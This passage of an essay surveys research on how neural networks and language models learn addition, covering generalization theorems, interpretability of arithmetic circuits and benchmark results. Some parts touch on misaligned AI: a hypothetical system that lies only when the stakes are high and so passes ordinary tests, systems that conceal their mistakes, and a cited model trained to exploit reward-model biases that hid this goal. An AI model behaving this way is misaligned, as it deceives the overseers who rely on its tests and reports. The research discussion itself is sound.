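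A learner that looks for simple rules still faces these limits. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li study a learner that always chooses the simplest program that fits its examples. They prove that this learner has a calculable guarantee for a class of rules whenever any learner can have one, but it has no such guarantee for other classes. Finding the simplest program is also impractical in general.

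### A few long examples or many short ones

The theorems so far mostly assume that the learner sees every input up to some length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider how many random examples are enough. They study networks with any number of layers that round all their calculations and have no position encodings. Information that enters such a network's memory can't leave, so the network's behaviour passes through stages and never returns to an earlier one. The number of stages has a calculable limit, C. If two of these networks give the same outputs on all inputs of up to C tokens, they also give the same outputs on all longer inputs.

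A random example is informative only if it gets far enough through the stages. In the calculation by Henry and colleagues, each new token moves the comparison forward with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of different tokens. Suppose s is 10 and C is 5. At that minimum probability, five random tokens have a one in 100,000 chance of producing five moves, while 50 random tokens have about a 57% chance of producing at least five. To get the same guarantee, a learner would need about 57,000 times as many examples of length 5 as of length 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) also gives bounds on the number of examples. For networks that round in this way, those bounds can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest program for the task.

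With random examples, the guarantee is weaker. It limits the share of random inputs on which the network errs, so a network could satisfy it and still fail on something as unusual as 999…999 + 1. Long addition also seems to fall outside this theorem when the network has to answer in one pass, because a carry can switch on and off any number of times, and a network that never returns to an earlier stage can't track it.

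### Learning the steps

One way to exclude rival rules is to show the learner how to get the answers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network to move around a grid of squares. At each step it reads the symbol in its current square, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. Its training examples recorded every symbol and move of an expert program, but not the program's internal states. For decimal addition, it learned from 225 examples with at most three digits per number, and the best network made no errors on sums of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the computer ran out of memory.

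The expert program has 20 internal states and reads 12 symbols, so it can face only 240 combinations of state and symbol. Like the 200 column facts, these are few enough that short sums can show most or all of what the program does. Papazov and colleagues supplied the grid, the expert's method, and a network memory of 20 numbers, as many as the expert has states. But each number can take a vast range of values, so the network could in principle have far more than 20 states. The design doesn't exclude a hidden step counter that changes the rule later on.

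The evidence against such a counter is a test of 110 sums at each length. In 100 of them, each number was a single digit repeated, as in 999 + 111. Papazov and colleagues chose these because they had been especially hard for earlier networks. They acknowledge that the test can't prove the learning was exact. Their networks belong to a class that can imitate any computer program, and no general method can decide whether two programs always do the same thing.

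Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) do have a proof, for a task with more structure, in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. Their transformer evaluates bracketed expressions by repeatedly replacing the innermost brackets with their values. Working modulo 10, it turns ((2 + 3) × 4) into (5 × 4) and then 0, and stops when no brackets are left. They first set the weights by hand for true-or-false expressions and proved that this network handles any depth of brackets. They then trained networks of the same design from random weights on expressions one or two brackets deep, and these made no errors at depths of up to 30.

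The design allows few rival rules. The network finds the deepest brackets by keeping a running count, evaluates each innermost expression separately, and rounds many of its weights to values such as −1, 0 and 1. Every expression must come with complete brackets, so the network never has to work out the expression's structure. A standard looped transformer with the same training scored close to chance on expressions only slightly deeper than those in training. The design makes the network reliable but narrows the range of tasks it can do. Ito and colleagues say that it does not directly support long addition with carrying.

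### Requirements in place of sums

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a similar theory for the behaviour people want from AI systems. It extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on a random sample of cases carries over to other cases from the same source. In the extended version, called Aligned-PAC learning, each case is a whole requirement. A requirement has a range of situations, a way to score the system's failures in them from 0 to 1, and a maximum acceptable average score.

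They illustrate this with a self-driving car. Developers might train it to imitate human drivers, but people often roll through stop signs. Rare hazards also contribute so little to the average score that a car could raise its score by predicting ordinary driving better while becoming more dangerous in emergencies. Separate requirements prevent this because, once the car imitates ordinary driving well enough, doing it even better can't make up for failing the requirement about hazards.

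The aim is to minimise the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random from some source, including requirements not used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the "mis-alignment gap" as the average violation across the whole source minus the average violation across the training requirements. They measure a violation by squaring the amount by which a score exceeds its threshold. A large gap means that success in training was misleading, but a small gap is reassuring only if the system also did well in training.

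Their simplest test for a finished system is to draw new requirements at random, check each in a few situations, and accept the system only if it passes them all. Suppose each requirement is that the system conceal at most 5% of its mistakes in some line of work, such as accounting or cookery. The testers want to detect a system that exceeds this limit by more than 10 percentage points on more than 5% of the requirements, and will accept a 1% risk of missing it. According to the theorem, they should draw 185 requirements and check each in 35 conversations, for a total of 6,475 conversations.

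Each draw has a more than 5% chance of selecting a badly broken requirement, and 35 conversations expose it at least half the time. Each draw therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing the bad system, so the system's chance of passing all 185 draws is at most 0.975^185, or about 0.9%.

With so few conversations, the test can easily reject a good system. A system that concealed 3% of its mistakes in every line of work would satisfy every requirement, but to pass, it could conceal no more than one mistake in each set of 35, and it would almost certainly exceed that limit in at least one set. Even a system that concealed only 0.1% would have only about a 90% chance of passing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that their guarantee protects only against accepting a bad system. It also applies only if developers finalized the system before the test. If they use the results to improve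 it, they have to draw new requirements and test again.

The theory leaves two main questions open. One is how to choose requirements that capture what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write them, but it might share blind spots with the system under test. The other is how many requirements a system must learn from before it will satisfy new ones. They provide a training method that repeatedly shifts emphasis to the requirements a system has not yet met. Under strong assumptions about how well each round of training works, the method produces a mixture of models that satisfies all the training requirements, but they prove nothing about whether it will satisfy others.

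### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Limits on the learner | What the learner must get right | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-state machine | Ten states | Every sum of up to 20 columns | Every sum |
| Huang and colleagues | Low complexity, on a task that suits a limit transformer | Every input up to half the tested length, after an unknown stage | Every input up to the tested length |
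| Izzo and colleagues | One or two layers of a special kind | Every input up to a calculable length, with small errors | Every input, with small errors |
| Henry and colleagues | Rounded calculations and no position encodings | A large enough random sample of long inputs | Nearly all random inputs of any greater length |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | None | A random sample of new requirements | Most requirements from the same source, within a margin |

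The results about length depend on limiting the learner, and each assumes that the learner can represent the right rule. This assumption is reasonable for addition, because we can write the rule down and count the states it needs. An equivalent guarantee for honesty would need a limited class of possible policies, confidence that the class included an honest one, and a proof that short tests could distinguish that policy from the rest.

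Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid all this by relying on the source of the test's requirements and assuming nothing about the system. That is a considerable advantage when nobody knows what rule a large network has learned. But imagine a system that is honest unless it could gain more than a million dollars by lying. Its rule, like quus, changes past a threshold, in this case an amount of money. If the source never produces a situation with so much at stake, the system can pass every test. The guarantee remains true, but it covers only the situations the source can produce. To rule out such a system, testers would have to include high stakes in the source or have an independent reason to think the stakes don't affect the system's behaviour.

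Values can also conflict, which has no equivalent in long sums. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* that a combination of language models with different skills can still handle longer problems. They assume that each model already works at the longer length and that no two skills ever apply at the same step. The second assumption would often fail for values, since a single reply may have to be both honest and kind.

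## Inspections of the mechanisms networks use to add

The ten-state adding machine would be much easier to test if its internal states were visible, but real networks don't have labelled states. While a network processes a sum, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next, and researchers have to work out what these numbers stand for.

Researchers usually begin by recording the activations for many sums and looking for a pattern, such as a value that rises and falls with the last digit of the answer. Because a network can contain information it doesn't use, they then predict how a particular change to the activations should affect the answer, make the change and check the result. In activation patching, they run the network on two problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and copy part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from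 158 towards 38, the copied part influences the answer. In ablation, they delete part of the activations, or replace it with an average, and see what the network can no longer do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this with neuroscience, where experimenters also intervene on the parts of a system to explain its abilities.

### Adding by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

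The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, as if on a clock face with 113 positions, where the number a sits at 360a/113 degrees. The angles for 70 and 60 are 223.0° and 191.2°, which add up to 414.2°. That is one full turn plus 54.2°, the angle for 17. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113 from 130, which gives the correct answer, 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, then

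cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by calculating cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and smaller otherwise.

On the simple clock face, 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network avoids this problem by using five other circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart. On the first of these, 18 scores only 0.71, but 25 scores 0.998 because it lies 8 × 14 = 112 positions beyond 17, one short of a full turn. Lower scores on the other four circles rule out 25.

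| Possible answer to 70 + 60 | 14 apart | 35 apart | 41 apart | 42 apart | 52 apart | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The network gives the circles slightly different weights, but only the correct answer gets the maximum score on all five. This explanation is among the best supported for any network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the circles' five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, the network did slightly better than before.

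They also looked for the circles in versions of the network saved earlier in training. The circles had formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low, and accuracy improved suddenly later, as training removed the memorised answers. A test of behaviour halfway through would have found only memorisation. Inspection could have found the forming circles, but only if someone knew to look for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism and then search for it in earlier versions.

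Even the finished network could not extrapolate to larger numbers, because it had one input for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 113 or above. The test pairs were new combinations of numbers it had already seen in training.

### Equal scores from different procedures

Other networks seem to learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59. They use the name Clock for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, and Pizza for a second one. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it finds the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the points halfway between 12 and 2 and halfway between 11 and 3 both lie in the direction of 1. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line determines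 the answer.

This procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the procedure is still unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs certain distances apart. With three circles, it got 91% right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A Clock network with three circles got 100% right, whatever the distance between the two numbers.

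Both kinds of network can learn the task, so a high score does not show which procedure a network uses. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza procedure in parallel.

Later researchers have disputed how different the two procedures are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of learned circuits, treating all the neurons that work on one circle as a group. They concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, described more abstractly. The disagreement is partly about how much detail should count in deciding whether two procedures are the same. The details matter for predicting errors, since the cut-down networks failed on different sums.

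### Spirals and rough rules in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, so their methods could be much messier. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models with six to eight billion weights each, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

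Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a kind of spiral. One part of the representation increases steadily with the size of the number, and the rest consists of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for instance, 36 and 46 share a position because both end in 6. To check that GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations for that number with the values their formula predicted for the original one. This had 86% of the effect of copying in the original number's actual activations, compared with 37% when the values came from a smooth curve without circles.

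In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the spirals for the two numbers into one for their sum, and the later layers turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two spirals. Their account also fits Llama less well, and they think Llama probably uses other methods too.

The spiral helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. These errors seem to arise when the later layers read the answer off the spiral. Two numbers that differ by 10 share a position on three of the four circles, so the model also gives a high score to answers that are 10 too high or too low. The wrong answers alone could mislead someone about the cause, because forgetting to carry would also give 85 for 36 + 59. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when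 the units digits added up to 10 or more, as they would be if GPT-J were forgetting to carry.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that most of the important individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer, follow a heuristic, or rough rule. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Another kind responds when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they consider neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

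They also found that disabling all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. They were less successful at explaining mistakes. They expected the model to fail on problems that few rules covered, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right. The neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less total support when the model failed. Knowing the mechanism in this much detail would not have helped much in predicting which problems Llama would get wrong.

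The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rough rule, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a direct connection between the two accounts in Llama-3.1-8B, where just 28 neurons in one layer are central to addition and fall into groups that each compute the sum on a circle of a particular size.

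Llama uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They also copied results from month questions the model had got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October. In 63% of these trials, the model then gave the correct total, which is 30 in this example. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. This is a failure of performance in a fairly strict sense, and the wrong month alone would not have revealed it. Unlike the young stallholders in India, who often failed to use their market methods on school problems, Llama does use its method in the new setting and goes wrong afterwards.

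None of these mechanisms includes the step-by-step carrying that long sums require. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore questions whether models rely on the circuits found so far. It notes that earlier research detected information about carries in a model's activations but did not show that the model used it. A network can learn to represent carries explicitly, as *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found in a small network trained on multiplication in a suitable format. That paper suggests that large language models don't do this because their training data never required it. Most experiments on language models also used numbers small enough for the model to read as single tokens, so they provide little evidence about how models add numbers split into several tokens.

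### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once, one that estimates the answer and one that computes its last digit. According to Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the first path puts the sum near 92, the second gives 5 as the last digit, and together they produce 95.

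When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such examples. The pupils Resnick interviewed explained borrowing well but then got their sums wrong, and their wrong answers at least showed that there was a problem. Claude's answer was right, and the method it described would also have given the right answer, so a teacher checking both would have found no mistake.

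One example doesn't show that models are always wrong about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations, checked whether the model reported it, and found that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a decision and the model's report about it depend on the same internal computation, a check that Claude's account of its addition would presumably fail.

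The same mismatch would be more serious if it concerned values. A system might give an honest answer and explain that honesty requires it, but have produced the answer for an unrelated reason that won't apply next time. Inspection can sometimes help detect such hidden causes. Anthropic also reports on a version of Claude deliberately trained to exploit the biases of the automated systems that score a model's answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found internal features that corresponded to it. This is encouraging, though a deliberately planted goal is easier to find than one nobody suspects. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and a person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

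### Whether an unfamiliar method counts as understanding

If understanding addition means having an internal procedure for it, these findings may seem to count against the language models. Nikankin and colleagues write that "true algorithmic comprehension" would let a model generalize to new problems, but they found no robust algorithm in the models they studied. Claude combines a rough guess with a last digit, which does not look much like comprehension either.

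Queloz and Beckmann think this reasoning is often mistaken, and call it the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a word problem contains "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But Claude combines its rough estimate with the last digit, which supplies what the estimate lacks. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing when "sound circuitry" produces its output. By this they mean internal parts that together reflect the structure of the task, are correctly activated by the case at hand, and control the answer. The parts need not resemble anything a person would do, and the model need not use the same ones every time, since networks often contain several mechanisms that can do the same job.

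Without some limit, almost any method that gets the right answers could count as understanding, so Queloz and Beckmann tie soundness to a particular task and range of cases. The two-path method shows why the range matters. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the correct last digit is always the right answer. When the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. A fairly rough estimate is enough for two-digit numbers. For 50-digit numbers, an estimate that close would need nearly every digit right, so the "rough" path would have to do almost the whole sum. Claude could therefore understand two-digit addition without having a method for long sums. It might use a different method when it writes out its working, which is why Queloz and Beckmann also count the conditions of use as part of the range.

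It seems an unfamiliar method can count as understanding in the procedural sense, but only over the range where someone has shown, or has good reason to think, that it works. Procedural understanding does not settle whether the model understands addition in the explanatory sense. People who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out, but in a language model the two abilities may depend on separate mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said no. The experimenters called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann find that too harsh, because the model had the relevant knowledge, even if that knowledge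 did not control what it wrote.

People may also be unable to follow some of the methods a network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model can use but that nobody can translate into human terms. If a model relied heavily on such concepts, it might understand a subject well, but inspection could not confirm this. Addition has been easier to inspect because researchers already knew the trigonometry that the networks used.

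Inspection can also show that a model has learned more than its failures suggest. Researchers trained a transformer on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis and found that its outputs sometimes implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the city's map. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a later inspection found an accurate map in the model's activations, but the model failed to track its position on it during detours and on trips twice as long as those in training. The model would still send a passenger the wrong way, but its developers would need to improve how it tracks its position rather than teach it the streets again.

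## Tests of large language models on long sums

Few people outside an AI company can inspect its best models, so most evidence about how those models add comes from their answers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random sums of two numbers and asked the models, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, accepting a reply with several numbers if any of them was right.

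Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a fair number of mistakes at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones.

Most of the wrong answers came from two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if the digits of one had been shifted left or right, so 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a borderline carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly borderline carry errors, while those of the other two models were mostly misalignments.

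GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. The likely reason is that it reads a number in three-digit tokens, starting from the left, and puts any leftover digits in a shorter token. It reads 289,173 as 289 and 173, which matches the usual grouping by thousands. But it reads 2,891,734 as 289, 173 and 4, so "289" stands for 2,890,000, and only the number of digits that follow indicates this. The sizes of the shifts in misaligned numbers fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, while Gemini and Gemma, which read one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one. Token length can't fully explain the misalignment, though, because the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall.

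### How small errors add up

Borderline carries, where a column totals 9 or 10, are common. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. With a carry coming in, nine pairs total 9 and ten total 10. Either way, 19 of the 100 pairs are borderline, so adding two random 100-digit numbers produces about 19 borderline columns.

If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other errors, it gets a sum with n borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this is about 0.83 when n is 19 and about 0.15 at 1,000 digits, where n is about 190. A single rule with a constant 1% error rate per borderline carry would produce this decline, so falling accuracy doesn't show that a model switches to another rule for long numbers.

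Bie and colleagues tested this idea on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They set p to match each model's score, then predicted how many borderline carries the model would get right before its first mistake. The prediction was very close for Gemma and roughly right for several others, though some models did better than predicted on the last borderline carry.

Other evidence suggests that errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long additions and on tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. For every combination of model and task, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. If errors were independent, each extra step would have multiplied the chance of success by the same factor.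 Both findings could be true, because Bie and colleagues kept the number of borderline carries at 15, so their test could not show whether p rises as sums get longer.

Breaking a long task into parts seems to help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of symbols from quantum physics, it got half the problems right at a length of about 80 symbols. When it worked in two halves and joined the results, it reached the same accuracy at 136 symbols. This suggests that the model could do the operation but had trouble sustaining it over long strings, although Hou and colleagues did not try splitting the task for addition.

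The concentration of errors at column totals of 9 and 10 also suggests how the models add. Someone who works from right to left has no reason to find a column total of 10 harder than one of 17. But a model that writes only the answer starts on the left and has to judge each carry in advance. In 289 + 173, the last two digits of each number add up to 162, so even a rough estimate shows a carry into the hundreds. In 248 + 351, they add up to 99, and a slight overestimate produces a carry that shouldn't be there. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a matching pattern inside language models, where carry errors cluster near the boundary between one carry value and the next. So these models seem to have been estimating carries, usually well enough, and were probably not following the school procedure with occasional lapses.

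### Newer models and written working

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the best do far better when they can reason in writing before they answer. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten models on sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for some of these models, all tested on 31 October 2026 with reasoning set to high.

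| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the two longest sets of sums, GPT-6.1 Sol had 26,000 columns to add and gave three wrong answers. If each came from a single misstep, that is about one misstep in 8,700 columns. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors, and most of those by DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss, occurred because the model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude finished every sum well within the limit. Their wrong answers looked just like their right ones and differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits.

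A model that writes out its working can still be misled by how a problem looks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares three versions of a model, saved at different stages of training, on short sums. All three got at least 96.8% right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66% to 74% right when the digits suggested a long run of carries that did not occur. A tester who relied on sums like 999 + 1 to expose a faulty rule would have missed this weakness.

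Without written working, even short multiplications are hard for small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and left room only for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random wrong digits. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, it would be much more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682. It seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, which would make sense if it represents numbers on circles like those that researchers found in other models. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, and the estimated-carry explanation did not fit the multiplication errors. Findings about how one model adds may therefore not apply to another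 model, or even to another operation.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as text, pictures and sound. The models could report the numbers with more than 99% accuracy in each form but often failed to multiply them, so misreading is not the main cause of their errors.

Being able to run code removes most of the difficulty of long sums. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could do so usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. This is a sensible way to add but weak evidence of understanding, because the computer does the addition when a program contains "A + B". Writing such a program shows that the model recognises when to add. A program that worked column by column, without using the computer's own addition on the full numbers, would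 be better evidence that the model has learned the procedure.

Mohsenvand also built a system that divides this knowledge between a model and a program. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, could not do any of the ten-digit sums by itself. After further training on the column facts, it processed one column at a time, while an ordinary program supplied the columns in order and recorded its outputs. Together they got every sum and product in the comparison right. Because the model receives only the current column, it can meet only 242 different cases in addition, counting blanks, and Mohsenvand checked them all. As with the ten-state machine described earlier, the answers must therefore be right at any length if the program works properly, but here the guarantee applies to a real network.

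The guarantee depends on hiding the earlier steps from the model. Mohsenvand proved that when a model can read them, as it does in ordinary written reasoning, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on some longer problem.

### New symbols and swapped numbers

Longer sums are only one kind of unfamiliar case. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model that applies a rule from one that relies on similar cases in its training data. A model that relies on similar cases should struggle with a sum that looks different from those cases but requires the same calculation.

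Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced each digit in addition problems with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, GPT-4o's from 93.4% to 9.6% and DeepSeek V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. Extra training in one notation did not carry over to the other. Further training on ordinary sums raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them from 83% to 97% but lowered its accuracy on symbols from 0.6% to zero. Training on symbols instead raised its accuracy on symbols to 31% but reduced its accuracy on ordinary sums to zero.

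They conclude that the models match patterns and have not grasped the rule, but a similar experiment suggests this is too sweeping. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used shorter sums, of three to five digits, and gave the model a key to the symbols each time. It also put spaces between the symbols and accepted answers in ordinary digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o1 got every sum right, and GPT-4o got 94%. So at least some of the models that failed the earlier test could add in unfamiliar symbols under easier conditions.

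De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols that spelled out a sentence. In one problem, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34,825 + 6,071. On problems like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 40%, although it always recognised that it had to add. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, also fell to 40% and sometimes answered the question instead of doing the sum. The researchers take the results as evidence that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities. But o1 got 94% right on the most misleading sentences and 100% on all the others, which is hard to explain if it could not separate a symbol's assigned meaning from its usual one. The experiment does show that a distraction can interfere with a calculation a model is able to do, which tests with longer sums would not reveal.

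Yan and colleagues also swapped the two numbers, since anyone who understands addition knows that A + B = B + A. Qwen2.5-7B got one order right and the other wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%. Random errors would produce roughly the same rate, because a model that gets 83% of sums right would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14%, of pairs. When the researchers made the model's output more random and asked ten times, fewer than 1% of pairs failed in this way every time. Most of the failures therefore add little evidence beyond the 83% score.

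In the remaining test, any improvement on longer numbers counts as a sign that a model lacks a consistent rule. But GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so an improvement could also occur because the numbers in a longer sum divide in a way that is easier to read.

### Children's counting tasks for models

Rane, Ku and colleagues, in *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (2024), adapted the Give-N task for Parti, a family of models that make pictures from text. They typed requests such as "five lemons" and had people count the objects in the pictures. The largest model was fairly reliable up to four and had some success with five and six, but did poorly from seven upwards. All three model sizes did unexpectedly well on nine, possibly because they often drew nine objects in a three-by-three grid. Unusual descriptions, such as "three spiky dogs", generally made the counts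 less accurate.

The researchers compare the models to children of three or four who understand small numbers but not yet all the numbers they can count to. The scores look similar, but a child who learns the cardinal principle starts counting the lemons out, and the pictures don't show whether a model counts at all. A model could produce nine objects without counting by using a familiar arrangement like the grid.

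Newer language models can count much longer lists, but they make some errors that children probably wouldn't. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), when a list was too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. It also made this kind of error when answering in words, for example "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. A child who loses her place would usually be wrong by a few. The model seems to have kept the tens and units but lost a hundred, which is hard to explain as a simple failure to follow the list.

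### Easy sums and hard theorems

The same technology now produces research mathematics. Bolton and colleagues mention that AI has settled some of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People learn to add long before they can do research mathematics, so it seems natural to suspect that a system that adds badly can't really understand advanced mathematics.

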